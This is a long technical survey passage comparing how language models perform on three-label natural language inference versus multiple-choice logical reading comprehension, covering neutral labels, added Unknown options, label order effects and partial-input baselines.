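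Models without long reasoning typically got fewer than 20% of pairs right when the formulas had 25 or more variables. GPT-5 got 79% of pairs right at 25 variables and 35% at 50, although most of its runs at 50 timed out. In *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026), the older Llama3-70B labeled 80% of unsatisfiable problems as satisfiable.

In NLI terms, a model that calls P and not-h satisfiable when they are not has missed a proof of h. A model that always judged P satisfiable with h and also with not-h would label every item neutral. But a random formula with 25 variables has around 90 clauses, far more than the logic in a typical exam passage, so these results are better evidence of the direction of the error than of its size on ordinary text.

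First-order logic adds words like "all" and "some", and there the labels differ in whether a machine can always confirm them. Situations can contain infinitely many things, so no one can list every situation. Proofs are finite, though, and a machine can list them one after another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) explains that such a machine eventually reaches a proof of any formula that is true in all situations. Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no machine can list all the satisfiable formulas, meaning those true in at least one situation.

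If the right label is entailment or contradiction, a long enough search will confirm it, but no general procedure can confirm every correct neutral label. Any formula can be the premise, paired with a hypothesis about something the formula doesn't mention, and the pair is neutral exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A procedure that confirmed every correct neutral label would therefore also confirm the satisfiability of every satisfiable formula, which Church ruled out.

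Benchmark items are rarely complicated enough for this limit to matter, but a similar problem arises in practice, because a theorem prover that runs out of time without finding a proof has not settled whether the argument is valid. *Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (2026) never infers that an argument is invalid from a failure to prove it valid. It uses one prover mainly to find proofs and another mainly to find countermodels, which are situations that make the premises true and the conclusion false. A language model that must choose one of three labels can't leave the question open, and neutral is the natural answer when it has found no proof.

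Building countermodels is a separate skill. *LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) includes the invalid argument "all F are G, and a is G, so a is F." Two objects are enough for a countermodel if both are G, only one is F, and a is the one that is not F. If a is instead the object that is F, the premises are still true and so is the conclusion. The argument would therefore be neutral as an NLI item, because the conclusion can be true or false when the premises are true.

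GPT-4o built a correct countermodel for only 10.0% of the invalid arguments it was given, although it scored 86.3% when choosing which of six conclusions followed from a set of premises. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 13.3% on the first task and 95.2% on the second, and the reasoning model o3 scored nearly 99% on both. Across all the models tested, about three-quarters of the failed countermodels were properly written but did not refute the argument, usually because they made a premise false. The older chat models could often recognize what followed without being able to produce the evidence that a neutral label requires, but by 2025 the best reasoning models could do both.

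### What the answer options supply

Because exactly one multiple-choice option is right, a candidate can answer by elimination. In the seminar example, if the five remaining participants are all older men, options A, B and C are all false. The answer must then be D, even if the candidate has not proved it. In NLI, a situation that makes a hypothesis false shows only that the hypothesis is not entailed. The reasoner must still choose between neutral and contradiction, which multiple choice never requires.

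The guarantee that only one option follows from the passage also lets a candidate rule out options by comparing them. Yu and colleagues print a ReClor question about children who learn to read by a method that emphasizes how words sound. The right option is that some children taught this way are not prevented from learning how letters represent sounds. A wrong option is that the method succeeds in teaching many children how letters represent sounds. If the wrong option were true, the right one would be true as well, so a candidate can reject the wrong option before reading the passage. As an NLI hypothesis, the wrong option would be neutral, and the reasoner would have to think of a situation that makes it false, such as the children learning their letters at home.

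Comparing answer options also removes the need for a cut-off. A model that can only roughly judge how well each option fits the passage still answers correctly if it ranks the right one first. Given a single hypothesis, as in natural language inference, the model has to decide whether "well supported" amounts to "must be true" and whether "unlikely" amounts to "must be false".

When models aren't told that only one conclusion is right, they often accept some that do not follow. In the six-conclusion task, Rabern and colleagues asked which conclusions followed, if any, without saying how many. Of the 980 wrong answers, 58.4% included the right conclusion along with others that did not follow. If the models had been told that only one was right, they would have had to choose among them, and some would have chosen correctly.

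Many exam questions test something other than entailment. In ReClor's test set, 44% of questions ask about flaws, needed assumptions, or facts that would strengthen or weaken an argument. An option that strengthens or weakens an argument usually adds information, and the candidate has to judge whether that information makes the conclusion more or less likely.

Flaw questions can involve the same logic as a neutral label. In one ReClor passage, the argument is that we have a basis for criticizing laws if their purpose is people's happiness, so if that is not their purpose, we have no such basis. The error is the same as in the wedding example, where nothing follows about Sue when Mary stays away. On the exam, the candidate picks a description of the mistake from four options. In an NLI version, the reasoner would get only the two premises and the conclusion, and would have to notice without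 a hint that the conclusion does not follow.

### A toy reasoner

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much these differences could affect scores. Suppose a reasoner finds a proof with probability q whenever one exists, never makes a false proof, and answers "neutral" when it finds none. With q = 0.5, it gets half of the entailment and contradiction items right, and all of the neutral ones. If the three labels are equally common, its accuracy is (2q + 1)/3, or 67%.

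On four-option questions about what follows from a passage, if the same reasoner proves the right option half the time and guesses at random otherwise, it scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 62.5%. Its raw score is higher on NLI, but its chance-corrected score is 0.50 on both tasks. Logic alone therefore gives no reason to expect a lower total score with three labels.

With better guesses, the multiple-choice score overtakes the NLI score. If the guesses are right 52% of the time, which is the accuracy a model reached in one test with the passages withheld, the multiple-choice score rises to 76%, nine points above NLI.

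| Chance of finding a proof (q) | NLI, balanced labels | Four options, blind guessing | Four options, 52% of guesses right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 62.5% | 76.0% |
| 0.7 | 80.0% | 77.5% | 85.6% |
| 0.9 | 93.3% | 92.5% | 95.2% |

The gap shrinks as the reasoner finds more proofs, because it guesses less often. The narrower gaps among the 2025 reasoning models are at least consistent with this.

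The reasoner's score on NLI also depends on the mix of labels. If a share n of the items is neutral, it scores q + (1 − q)n. On multiple choice it scores q + (1 − q)g, where g is the share of its guesses that are right, so it does worse on NLI only if g is larger than n.

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, use the same baseline to measure how much real models gain from seeing options. They take a model's accuracy without options, add the points it would get by guessing blindly on the remaining questions, and count any accuracy above that total as exploitation of the options. By this measure, the toy reasoner whose guesses are right 52% of the time gains 13.5 points from exploiting the options.

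Models can guess among answer options much better than chance. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six chatbots answered about 70% of news questions correctly without options and 86.9% with five options. Blind guessing would have raised the score to only about 76%, leaving roughly ten points unexplained. The researchers attribute the difference partly to eliminating wrong options. The questions test fact-finding, so the effect may differ in size on logic tasks.

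### Two opposite errors

The toy reasoner errs only by missing proofs, so all its errors are neutral answers to items that the premises settle. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* calls such an answer an "epistemic" Unknown, because it reflects the model's uncertainty and not a gap in the premises. The toy reasoner's perfect score on neutral items is partly undeserved, since it never searches for the two situations that would justify the label.

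Real models do miss proofs in this way. Canoğlu and Qara (2026) report in *Prove What You Can* that models often derive correct intermediate facts, stop before reaching the hypothesis and answer Uncertain. In their method, a theorem prover checks each step the model wrote and keeps those it can prove. If the model answered Uncertain, the prover then tries to derive h, then not-h, from the premises and the steps it kept. Across five models and four datasets, this corrected 326 labels and made 19 correct ones wrong, so in most of the changed cases a proof existed that the model had not finished.

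A reader who misses a proof keeps a situation that the premises exclude, which pushes the answer towards neutral. Unstated assumptions cause the opposite error, because the reader drops a situation that the premises allow. For example, a reader who takes Mary and Sue to be inseparable leaves out the situation in which only Sue went, so "Sue was there" seems to entail "Mary was there". If the assumption counts against the hypothesis, it pushes a neutral item towards contradiction instead. In *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), most models mislabelled many neutral pairs as entailment or contradiction.

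If the toy reasoner also makes such an assumption on 30% of neutral items, its NLI accuracy falls from 67% to 57%, below its score on four-option questions with blind guessing. Assumptions can also mislead exam candidates, but some questions require them. The passage in ReClor's headlights question never states that careful drivers have fewer collisions, and a candidate must assume this to explain why the right option resolves the discrepancy.

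## Experiments that change the answer options

If the answer options account for part of the gap, changing them but not the text should change the scores. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, using logic questions whose correct answer was always True or False. They gave each question to a model twice, once with only those two options and once with Unknown added. They call choosing Unknown abstention.

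### Adding an Unknown option

The October 2026 version of the study uses 500 items each from the datasets FLD and FOLIO, half of them True and half False. FLD has machine-generated facts in odd English, with proofs of 1 to 20 steps. FOLIO has premises that people wrote in ordinary English. For comparison, the team added Unknown as a fifth option to 500 four-option questions from each of four exam sets: LogiQA, ARC (school science), MedQA (medical licensing) and MMLU (general academic knowledge).

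On FLD and FOLIO, accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose Unknown 34.5% of the time. On the four exam sets, accuracy fell by 1.2 points on average. On LogiQA, the only one of the four that tests logic, the drop ranged from 0.4 to 4.2 points.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy without Unknown | The same, chance-corrected | Accuracy with Unknown | Chose Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
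| FLD | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4% | 0.57 | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| FLD | GPT-5.4-nano | 61.9% | 0.24 | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| FLD | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 76.5% | 0.53 | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| FOLIO | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.0% | 0.74 | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| FOLIO | GPT-5.4-nano | 84.2% | 0.68 | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| FOLIO | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 88.0% | 0.76 | 79.2% | 15.4% |
| LogiQA | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73.4% | 0.65 | 69.2% | 3.6% |
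| LogiQA | GPT-5.4-nano | 50.6% | 0.34 | 50.2% | 5.6% |
| LogiQA | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 69.7% | 0.60 | 68.1% | 7.4% |

The chance-corrected column suggests that most of the drop occurs because lucky guesses raise accuracy when Unknown is not an option. On FLD and FOLIO, the accuracy with Unknown is always within four points of the corrected score without it, as we would expect if the models had been guessing on hard items and stopped when they could answer Unknown.

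On LogiQA, the models kept guessing even when they could choose Unknown. GPT-5.4-nano's corrected score of 0.34 implies that it guessed on about two-thirds of the questions, yet it chose Unknown on only 5.6% of them. Adding an Unknown option therefore removes points earned by lucky guesses in the True/False format but hardly any in the four-option format. This would widen the gap in raw scores between NLI and reading comprehension even if the models reasoned equally well on both.

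Models recover some of those points on a real three-label test, because Unknown is sometimes correct. Ling and colleagues also ran 600 items whose gold label was Unknown, and the models chose it on 85.1% of them. If the three labels were equally common, the models' accuracy would be 68%, for a corrected score of 0.52, compared with 0.59 with two labels. The third label lowers these models' performance, but by much less than the drop of 19.8 points suggests.

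The scores come from models that a partner company ran on its own hardware. The team found that these models performed very differently from the public versions and was still investigating why, so the scores don't describe the public versions. Each model answered with and without the Unknown option on the same system, so the difference affects the comparison between those two conditions less than it affects the scores themselves.

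### Random words, letters and positions

Next, the team replaced "Unknown" with other words. "Indeterminate" and "I don't know" made no significant difference. Even the unrelated words "Triangular" and "Cerulean" had no significant effect in most tests. They changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points, and one model's output described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The researchers conclude that the extra option itself causes abstention, regardless of its wording.

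The prompt weakens that conclusion. It still asked the model to determine whether the hypothesis was "logically true, false, or undetermined" and then listed True, False and Cerulean, so a model could easily match Cerulean to "undetermined". The test shows that models can work out what a strange label stands for, but not that the label's meaning is irrelevant. A cleaner version would have removed "undetermined" from the instruction as well.

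The same wording complicates the comparison with the exam questions, because the True/False questions had two changes and the exam questions had one. For the exam questions, the team added "E. Unknown" to the list of options but did not change the instruction, so nothing else in the prompt suggested that a question might have no answer.

Other changes to the format had little effect on the abstention rate. Relabelling the options A, B and C while keeping every other word the same changed it by 1.7 points on average and by at most 6.3. Moving Unknown to the first, second or third position changed it by at most 4.1 points. The letter labels therefore do not seem to be why models do better at multiple choice.

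### Could the models have answered?

Ling and colleagues made a model choose True or False on the items where it had abstained, and it was right about 66% of the time. They take this as evidence that models often abstain on items they could answer.

How often the models withheld an answer they knew depends on how many of their correct answers were guesses. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share α of these items and guesses evenly between two options on the rest. Its accuracy is then α + (1 − α)/2, and setting this equal to 0.661 gives α = 0.32. By this estimate, the models knew about 32% of the answers they had withheld, and the other 68% were real failures.

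The researchers call 32% a strict lower bound, but that holds only if guesses are right no more than half the time. A model that has not found a proof may still have a hunch, and if hunches are right 55% of the time, the known share falls to 25%. The share also varies widely, from about 5% to 67% across the six combinations of model and dataset. The lowest share came from GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, which got 52.5% right, no better than chance, and supplied about a third of all the abstentions.

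On the second attempt, each model also received its earlier answer and a message telling it to pay more attention and to pick True or False, and that the question "can be reasoned out based on objective factors". This message strongly hinted that Unknown was wrong.

The original runs allow a rougher estimate without the hint. Adding the Unknown option lowered the models' accuracy by 19.8 points and led them to abstain on 34.5% of items. If their answers to the remaining items stayed the same, they had previously been right on 19.8/34.5, or 57%, of the items they later abstained on. This figure is between 55% and 60% for every combination of model and dataset. By the same calculation as before, a 57% success rate means they knew about 15% of those answers.

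Removing Unknown also gives a model information, just as the exam's rule that one option is correct does. If the only choices are True and False, a model that finds the hypothesis unproved can pick False without refuting it. One FOLIO item that the team prints illustrates this. Its premises establish that Jack is human and add that he is "either a human or a phone". The hypothesis is that Jack is a thing and an iPhone, and the gold label is False. GPT-5.4-nano answered Uncertain (FOLIO's name for Unknown) when that option was available, and False when it was removed.

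The label "false" is correct only if "either ... or" rules out being both. Otherwise the premises allow Jack to be both human and an iPhone, and the correct label is neutral. The model's chain of thought included the point that nothing forces Jack to be an iPhone. Ling and colleagues count this as refuting the hypothesis and say that the model erred only in its final answer. But showing that the hypothesis could be false rules out entailment but leaves neutral possible. If "or" is inclusive, the model's reasoning and its abstention were both correct.

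The team also asked the models whether they had abstained because the question was too difficult for them or because the information was insufficient to determine an answer. The models chose insufficient information 94.6% to 100% of the time. The researchers see a gap between what the models could do and what they reported. But Unknown means that the information is insufficient, so the models may mostly have been repeating the definition of the label they had picked. A model that missed a proof and concluded that none existed would give the same reason.

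### Chains of thought and the layers of the model

The researchers used a small NLI model to test whether the Unknown option damages the reasoning or only the final answer. The model took each chain of thought as the premise, kept the original hypothesis, and judged which label the reasoning supported. It failed to recover the gold label from 34.4% of the chains written without an Unknown option and from 37.0% of those written with one. On the same items, the accuracy of the final answers fell from 79.4% to 59.5%. So on average the reasoning had hardly changed, but the answers had become much worse.

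The average includes the two-thirds of items on which the models did not abstain. On the items where they did abstain, the reader's failure rate rose from 49.7% to 59.4%. With Unknown available, the reader found support for the gold label in 40.6% of these chains and for the opposite label in 37.4%, a nearly even split. The researchers acknowledge in an appendix that this does not show that the reasoning still contained the correct answer.

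In one example from FLD, the hypothesis is "Kendra is presidential". Without Unknown as an answer option, GPT-5.4-nano chained five facts together and proved it. With Unknown, the model found that it needed a certain greenbottle to be "a thirstiness" (the sentences are nonsense by design). It stopped when it found no single fact that stated this, although four of the other facts together proved it. The option seems to have made the model stop searching early, and a provable hypothesis can look neutral when the search is incomplete.

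The researchers also examined Olmo-3-7B, an open model, using the logit lens, a technique that turns the internal state at each of a model's layers into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. They tested three versions: the base model, trained only to predict text; one with supervised instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers; and one with reinforcement learning applied to the base model. They compared prompts with and without the Unknown option to measure how much the option raised the probability of "unknown" relative to the other two answers.

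The rise came in the last eight of 33 layers. On a logarithmic scale where 4.7 is about a hundredfold increase, it averaged 13.9 in the instruction-tuned version, 4.7 in the base model and 0.63 in the version trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers infer that the late layers override a correct answer still present in the middle layers, and that supervised instruction tuning is largely responsible.

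The comparison between versions is the stronger part of this evidence. Only one of the two prompts mentions "unknown" and explains when to use it, so the probability of "unknown" should rise with that prompt in any model that can follow instructions. The probe also never reads a True or False answer from the middle layers. The team acknowledges this and says it infers the preserved answer partly from the models' success when they had to choose True or False, but that evidence has the problems described above. The probe also requires a one-word answer, so it is weak evidence about models that reason at length first.

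### Proof length, training and model size

Models abstained more on longer proofs. Across the three main models, the number of steps in an FLD proof had a moderate rank correlation with abstention (0.32). Difficulty was not the only cause, since the abstention rate could exceed 20% even on proofs of one to three steps.

The abstentions were also stable. When the researchers repeated the questions three times, the models chose Unknown all three times on 66.1% of the items they had originally abstained on. If each answer were an independent draw, the figure would be 8.2%. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, increased abstention by at most 7.4 points. These results rule out noise, but they are as consistent with an inability to find the proof as with a bias toward Unknown, because a model that fails to find a proof once will usually fail again.

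To separate the effects of training and size, the team compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's open Gemma 4 models at four sizes. In the two smallest, instruction tuning raised both accuracy and abstention, and on FLD each point of accuracy gained came with 0.8 to 1.5 points of extra abstention. The researchers suggest that a model gets the same reward from its training data whether it abstains because the facts are insufficient or because the problem is hard, since the two answers look the same.

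At the two largest model sizes, the extra abstention had nearly vanished while the gain in accuracy remained. Part of the convergence came from the base models, which abstained more as they grew, but the instruction-tuned models also abstained less. The effect is therefore unlikely to explain any gap that remains in the strongest current models. Ling and colleagues did not test those, and their three main models are small, cheap members of their families. They also recommend extended reasoning to reduce the effect but report no experiment on it.

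### The order of the labels

The order in which an NLI prompt lists its three labels affects some models' answers more than the logic of the problem does. In *Implementing a Logical Inference System for Japanese Comparatives*, Mikami, Matsuoka and Yanaka (2025) tested three models on 71 Japanese problems about comparisons. In one problem, the model has to decide whether "PC-6082 is faster than ITEL-XZ" entails "PC-6082 is fast". It doesn't, because both could be slow. They wrote six prompts that differed only in the order of "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral".

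| Order of the labels | Swallow 8B | Swallow 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| entailment, contradiction, neutral | 61.9% | 64.7% | 74.6% |
| entailment, neutral, contradiction | 60.5% | 69.0% | 77.4% |
| contradiction, entailment, neutral | 22.5% | 67.6% | 77.4% |
| contradiction, neutral, entailment | 59.1% | 66.1% | 76.0% |
| neutral, entailment, contradiction | 60.5% | 76.0% | 78.8% |
| neutral, contradiction, entailment | 64.7% | 78.8% | 78.8% |

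Swallow 8B, a Japanese model built on Llama 3.1, fell from 61.9% to 22.5% when the options "entailment" and "contradiction" swapped places. The published precision and recall imply that it answered "contradiction" to about 61 of the 71 problems in the lower-scoring run, although only eight were contradictions. Its higher scores are also weak evidence of reasoning, since its best was 64.7% and a program that always answered "entailment" would get 59.2% (42 of 71).

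Swallow 70B varied by 14 points. It did best when "neutral" came first, with recall on neutral problems above 50%, compared with 10% in its worst run. GPT-4o varied by about four points, or three problems, which is negligible on a test this small.

Most benchmark prompts list the labels in a fixed order, so a weak model's NLI score can partly measure how well its preferences fit the prompt. The order effect is smaller in the stronger models here, and Ling and colleagues found little of it in 2026 models when they varied the position of Unknown. Multiple-choice questions also have order effects, but the correct letter changes between questions, so a preference for one position tends to average out. In NLI, a preference for one label affects every item with a different gold label.

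### The same questions in both formats

The ideal experiment would test a current model on exam passages, first with four answer options and then with each option as a separate hypothesis and three labels to choose from. Each of the published experiments below covers only part of this.

The material in *LogiQA 2.0* comes closest to an experiment that changes only the answer options, because its NLI and reading comprehension parts come from the same exam. In *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, two small models from 2024 had slightly higher raw accuracy on NLI than on multiple choice, though the samples for the two tasks may not contain the same questions.

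| Model | NLI, two labels | Four options | NLI, chance-corrected | Four options, chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8% | 48.8% | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 52.6% | 51.8% | 0.05 | 0.36 |

Correcting for chance reverses the order of the two tasks. With 500 NLI items, neither model's score is distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance, but both models scored well above chance on the four-option questions. The researchers then amplified internal signals they had found while the models processed formal proofs. This raised the NLI scores to 56.2% for both models and the four-option scores to 51.8% and 54.4%, but a large gap remained after correcting for chance.

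This is a large effect of format on closely related material. The neutral label can't be the cause, because the two-label version doesn't require a model to distinguish neutral from contradiction. A more likely cause is that the NLI version gives the model no other options to compare. But both models are small and old, and nobody has published the same comparison for the reasoning models that did well on LogiQA 2.0's exam questions.

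*Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (Song, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses much simpler problems. It presents the same 300 short problems, each of which requires combining three facts, both as five-option questions and as questions of the form "Is the answer X?" In the second form, the team tested every model with both the correct answer and a wrong one in place of X.

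| Model | Five options | Yes/no, X is correct | Yes/no, X is wrong | Five options, chance-corrected | Yes/no, chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.00% | 67.67% | 97.00% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| GPT-3.5 | 30.00% | 16.33% | 92.67% | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 7B | 39.33% | 99.33% | 19.00% | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.00% | 77.33% | 88.00% | 0.49 | 0.65 |

With the two halves of the yes/no test weighted equally, three of these four models did slightly better with five options than on the yes/no test, and Llama 3 8B did worse. A fifth model, with only a billion parameters, did badly on everything. The gap between formats was small and inconsistent, but the biases were very large. GPT-3.5 rejected nearly every proposed answer, and Gemma accepted nearly every one. A model can score well on false statements by rejecting whatever it fails to confirm. GPT-4o rejected wrong answers 97%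 of the time, but its reasoning was fully correct in only 68.33% of those cases.

Song and colleagues also made "Something else" the last of the five options. When it was the correct answer to every problem, GPT-4o chose it 83.67% of the time, GPT-3.5 10.67% and Gemma never. GPT-4o's reasoning was right in only 41.81% of those cases, so it was often marked correct because it failed to find an answer among the other options. In late 2024, weaker models avoided a catch-all option even when it was correct. The models in the later study overused "Unknown" on True/False questions but, like these weaker models, rarely chose it on the exam questions.

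Rewording a question as a statement doesn't seem to make the task harder for models. In *Reading Comprehension as Natural Language Inference*, Mishra, Patel and colleagues (2020) took RACE, a set of English exam questions for Chinese students, and used grammatical rules to merge each question with each of its four options into a statement. They trained RoBERTa on the original questions and on the statements, and it had to choose among four options in both cases. It scored 79.84% with questions and 82.09% with statements, even though the rules produced some poor English, such as "The best title of the passage's blame." *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks* (2020) reports that the two forms gave comparable results on four multiple-choice reading datasets.

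Testing in a single format can be unreliable even for knowledge questions that involve no logic. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice items as true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three wordings of each. They dropped items that made no sense without their options. GLM4-9B, a small open model, answered only 12.08% of the test items correctly in all four formats. Training on all four raised this to 19.61%, while training on more multiple-choice questions mainly raised the multiple-choice score. Some of the inconsistency comes from the rewriting, since human checkers found that about 8% of a sample of rewrites did not preserve the answer. The rest suggests that practice with one format carries over poorly to others, as the LogiEval team suspected.

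## Experiments that remove or change the text

Ling and colleagues kept the text of each problem and changed the answer options. A partial-input test instead removes the passage or premise, keeps the rest of the item unchanged, and measures how often a model still answers correctly.

If answering required the missing text, a model could do no better than guess or, in NLI, always give the most common label. A score above that baseline means the model can get some answers right from other sources, such as world knowledge, patterns in how the writers phrased correct answers, or memory of the item from training. The score doesn't identify which source the model used or show that the model relies on it when the text is present.

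### Questions without their passages

*JustLogic* includes a partial-input test in which GPT-4 received the question and answer options of each item, a few solved examples, and an instruction to answer from what it already knew. It got 52.1% right on LogiQA 2.0, where chance is 25%, and 40.0% on FOLIO, where chance is 33.3%. The chance-corrected scores are 0.36 and 0.10.

Llama 3 70B, an open model, scored 48.3% on LogiQA 2.0 and 43.3% on FOLIO. The prompt for both models also included a hint that the options were about equally common, but removing it changed no result by more than 3.5 points.

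A calculation shows how much this could inflate reading comprehension scores. GPT-4 scored 72.25% on LogiQA 2.0 in 2023, with the passages. Suppose it solved a share s of the questions from the passage and guessed the rest as well as it guesses with no passage. Then 0.7225 = s + (1 − s) × 0.521, so s = 0.42. If it instead guessed the rest at the chance rate of 25%, s would be 0.63. With s at 0.42, about 16 of GPT-4's 72 points came from guessing better than chance, which is more than the 12-point raw gap between LogiQA 2.0 and TaxiNLI.

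That is probably an overestimate. Questions that are easy to guess are likely to be easy to solve with the passage too, so the questions a model has to guess should be harder than average. The true share probably lies between the two figures.

The choice of assumption can reverse the order of the tasks. *JustLogic* also reports scores with the full text for two later models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The last column below uses GPT-4's success rate without the text for both models, though their own rates may differ.

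| Model | Dataset | Accuracy with the text | Share solved, if the rest are blind guesses | Share solved, if the rest are guesses as good as GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | LogiQA 2.0 | 64.5% | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o | FOLIO | 76.3% | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek R1 | LogiQA 2.0 | 87.6% | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek R1 | FOLIO | 86.2% | 0.79 | 0.77 |

DeepSeek R1 does slightly better on reading comprehension under the first assumption and slightly better on NLI under the second. GPT-4o does better on FOLIO under both assumptions, so it doesn't show the 2023 pattern on this pair of datasets.

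The researchers attribute the leak to prior knowledge and suggest that people who write items by hand tend to make the right answer agree with reality. This explanation fits FOLIO, where one hypothesis is about which country won the most medals at the last Summer Olympics. It fits LogiQA less well, since many of its civil service questions are about invented companies and surveys. There the wording of the options may matter more, and some of the questions may have been in GPT-4's training data.

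### Cues in exam options

Exam options also helped much weaker models guess the answers. For the 2020 ReClor paper, Yu and colleagues trained five small language models on the options alone, without the passage or question. The models got 42% to 43% of the test questions right. Correct options were slightly longer on average and contained certain words more often.

To find the questions whose answers leaked, the team trained each model four times from different random starting points. If any model got a question right all four times, the question went into an EASY set. A model guessing at random would do this on about 0.4% of questions. The EASY set contained 440 of the 1,000 test questions, and the other 560 formed the HARD set.

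The team then trained and tested models on complete questions. RoBERTa-large got 75.5% on EASY and 40.0% on HARD. OpenAI's original GPT got 73.0% on EASY and 23.8% on HARD, where it did no better than chance. Ten graduate students, who answered ten questions each, did better on HARD (67.2%) than on EASY (57.1%). This small sample gives no sign that the HARD questions were harder for people.

Leaked answers alone can't account for GPT-4's 87.20% accuracy on ReClor. If 44% of the questions it saw were EASY and it got all of them right, it would still have needed 77% accuracy on the HARD ones.

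### Cues in NLI hypotheses

NLI datasets have the same problem, which two teams documented in 2018. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on only the hypotheses of SNLI and MultiNLI, without the premises. It correctly predicted 67.0% of the labels on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI, where the most common label covers roughly 35%.

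The cues came from how crowd workers wrote the items. Each worker saw a premise and had to invent one hypothesis for each label, and many used the same shortcuts:

- For entailment, they made a detail more general, so a dog became an animal.
- For neutral, they added a purpose or a reason.
- For contradiction, they used a negative word such as "nobody", or had someone sleep through whatever the premise described.

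The instructions may have encouraged this. Their sample premise was about two dogs running through a field, and the sample hypotheses were that there are animals outdoors (entailment) and that some puppies are running to catch a stick (neutral).

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a neural classifier on only the hypotheses of ten datasets, and it beat the most-common-label baseline on six. It reached 69.0% on SNLI and 86.6% on SPR, where it beat the best published result for models that could also read the premises. It did no better than the baseline on SICK, whose makers generated the sentences by rule and asked people only to judge them. How much the hypothesis alone reveals about the label therefore varies a great deal from one NLI dataset to another.

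### Which format leaks more

The table puts these results on the chance-corrected scale.

| Dataset | Task | Model | Accuracy without the text | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | NLI | classifier trained on the hypotheses | 69.0% | 0.54 |
| MultiNLI | NLI | classifier trained on the hypotheses | 53.9% | 0.31 |
| ReClor | reading | small models trained on the options | 42–43% | 0.22–0.24 |
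| LogiQA 2.0 | reading | GPT-4, prompted | 52.1% | 0.36 |
| FOLIO | NLI | GPT-4, prompted | 40.0% | 0.10 |
| JustLogic | NLI | GPT-4, prompted | 33.7% | 0.01 |
| JustLogic | NLI | classifier trained on the hypotheses | 63.2% | 0.45 |

By these numbers, SNLI leaks the most. But a classifier trained on thousands of labelled hypotheses can learn that "nobody" usually means contradiction, while a prompted model has only what it learned in general training. The last two rows show this difference on *JustLogic*, which looked clean in the GPT-4 test even though a simple trained classifier got 63.2% from the hypothesis alone. The program that generated the items had wrapped nearly all True and False statements in phrases like "the claim that ... holds true" and left most Uncertain ones without them.

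*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) makes the same distinction between bias that a model acquires in pre-training and bias that it learns from a dataset's quirks. This distinction matters more than the ranking for explaining the gap between the two tasks. The 2023 evaluation prompted GPT-4 without training it on the datasets, so crowd workers' habits would have helped it little on MultiNLI, though they probably account for some of the fine-tuned RoBERTa's 26-point lead there. GPT-4 needed no such training to find the right option on exam questions without the passage. Leakage should therefore help a prompted model more on reading comprehension than on NLI, and it probably accounted for a good part of the gap in 2023. A firmer estimate would need a prompted model's scores on TaxiNLI and ConTRoL when it sees only the hypotheses.

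### Guessing without the text and reading it

A model that can guess the label without the text may still reason from the text when given it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this by editing premises. They chose SNLI items that either a classifier without the premise or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, and rewrote each premise so that the label changed. In one item, the hypothesis is that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise has her walking the ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. The new premise has her on the ox's back in the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows.

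A RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI, with its cues left in, gave the new label 76% to 90% of the time for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% of the time for neutral to entailment. Each figure rests on only 50 items. Still, a model that relied on the hypothesis alone would have kept giving the old label. The researchers call partial-input scores "agnostic warning signs", which show only that a model might be ignoring the text.

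*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) finds that models trained on complete items may still rely on cues in only part of the input, depending on the task and the data. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, describes a 2021 experiment in which BERT scored suspiciously well on NLI even when either the training or the test sentences had been corrupted into nonsense.

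There is less evidence for large prompted models, but *JustLogic* includes a relevant control. It paired each hypothesis with the paragraph from a different item, so the correct answer was nearly always Uncertain. GPT-4o-mini answered Uncertain on all 1,050 items, as a model that read the paragraph would, but this is weaker evidence of reading because it overuses that answer anyway. Llama 3 8B, which overuses it less, matched the original labels on 36.95% of items, close to the 35.0% that always answering Uncertain would match. Neither model could recover the original labels from the hypotheses alone.

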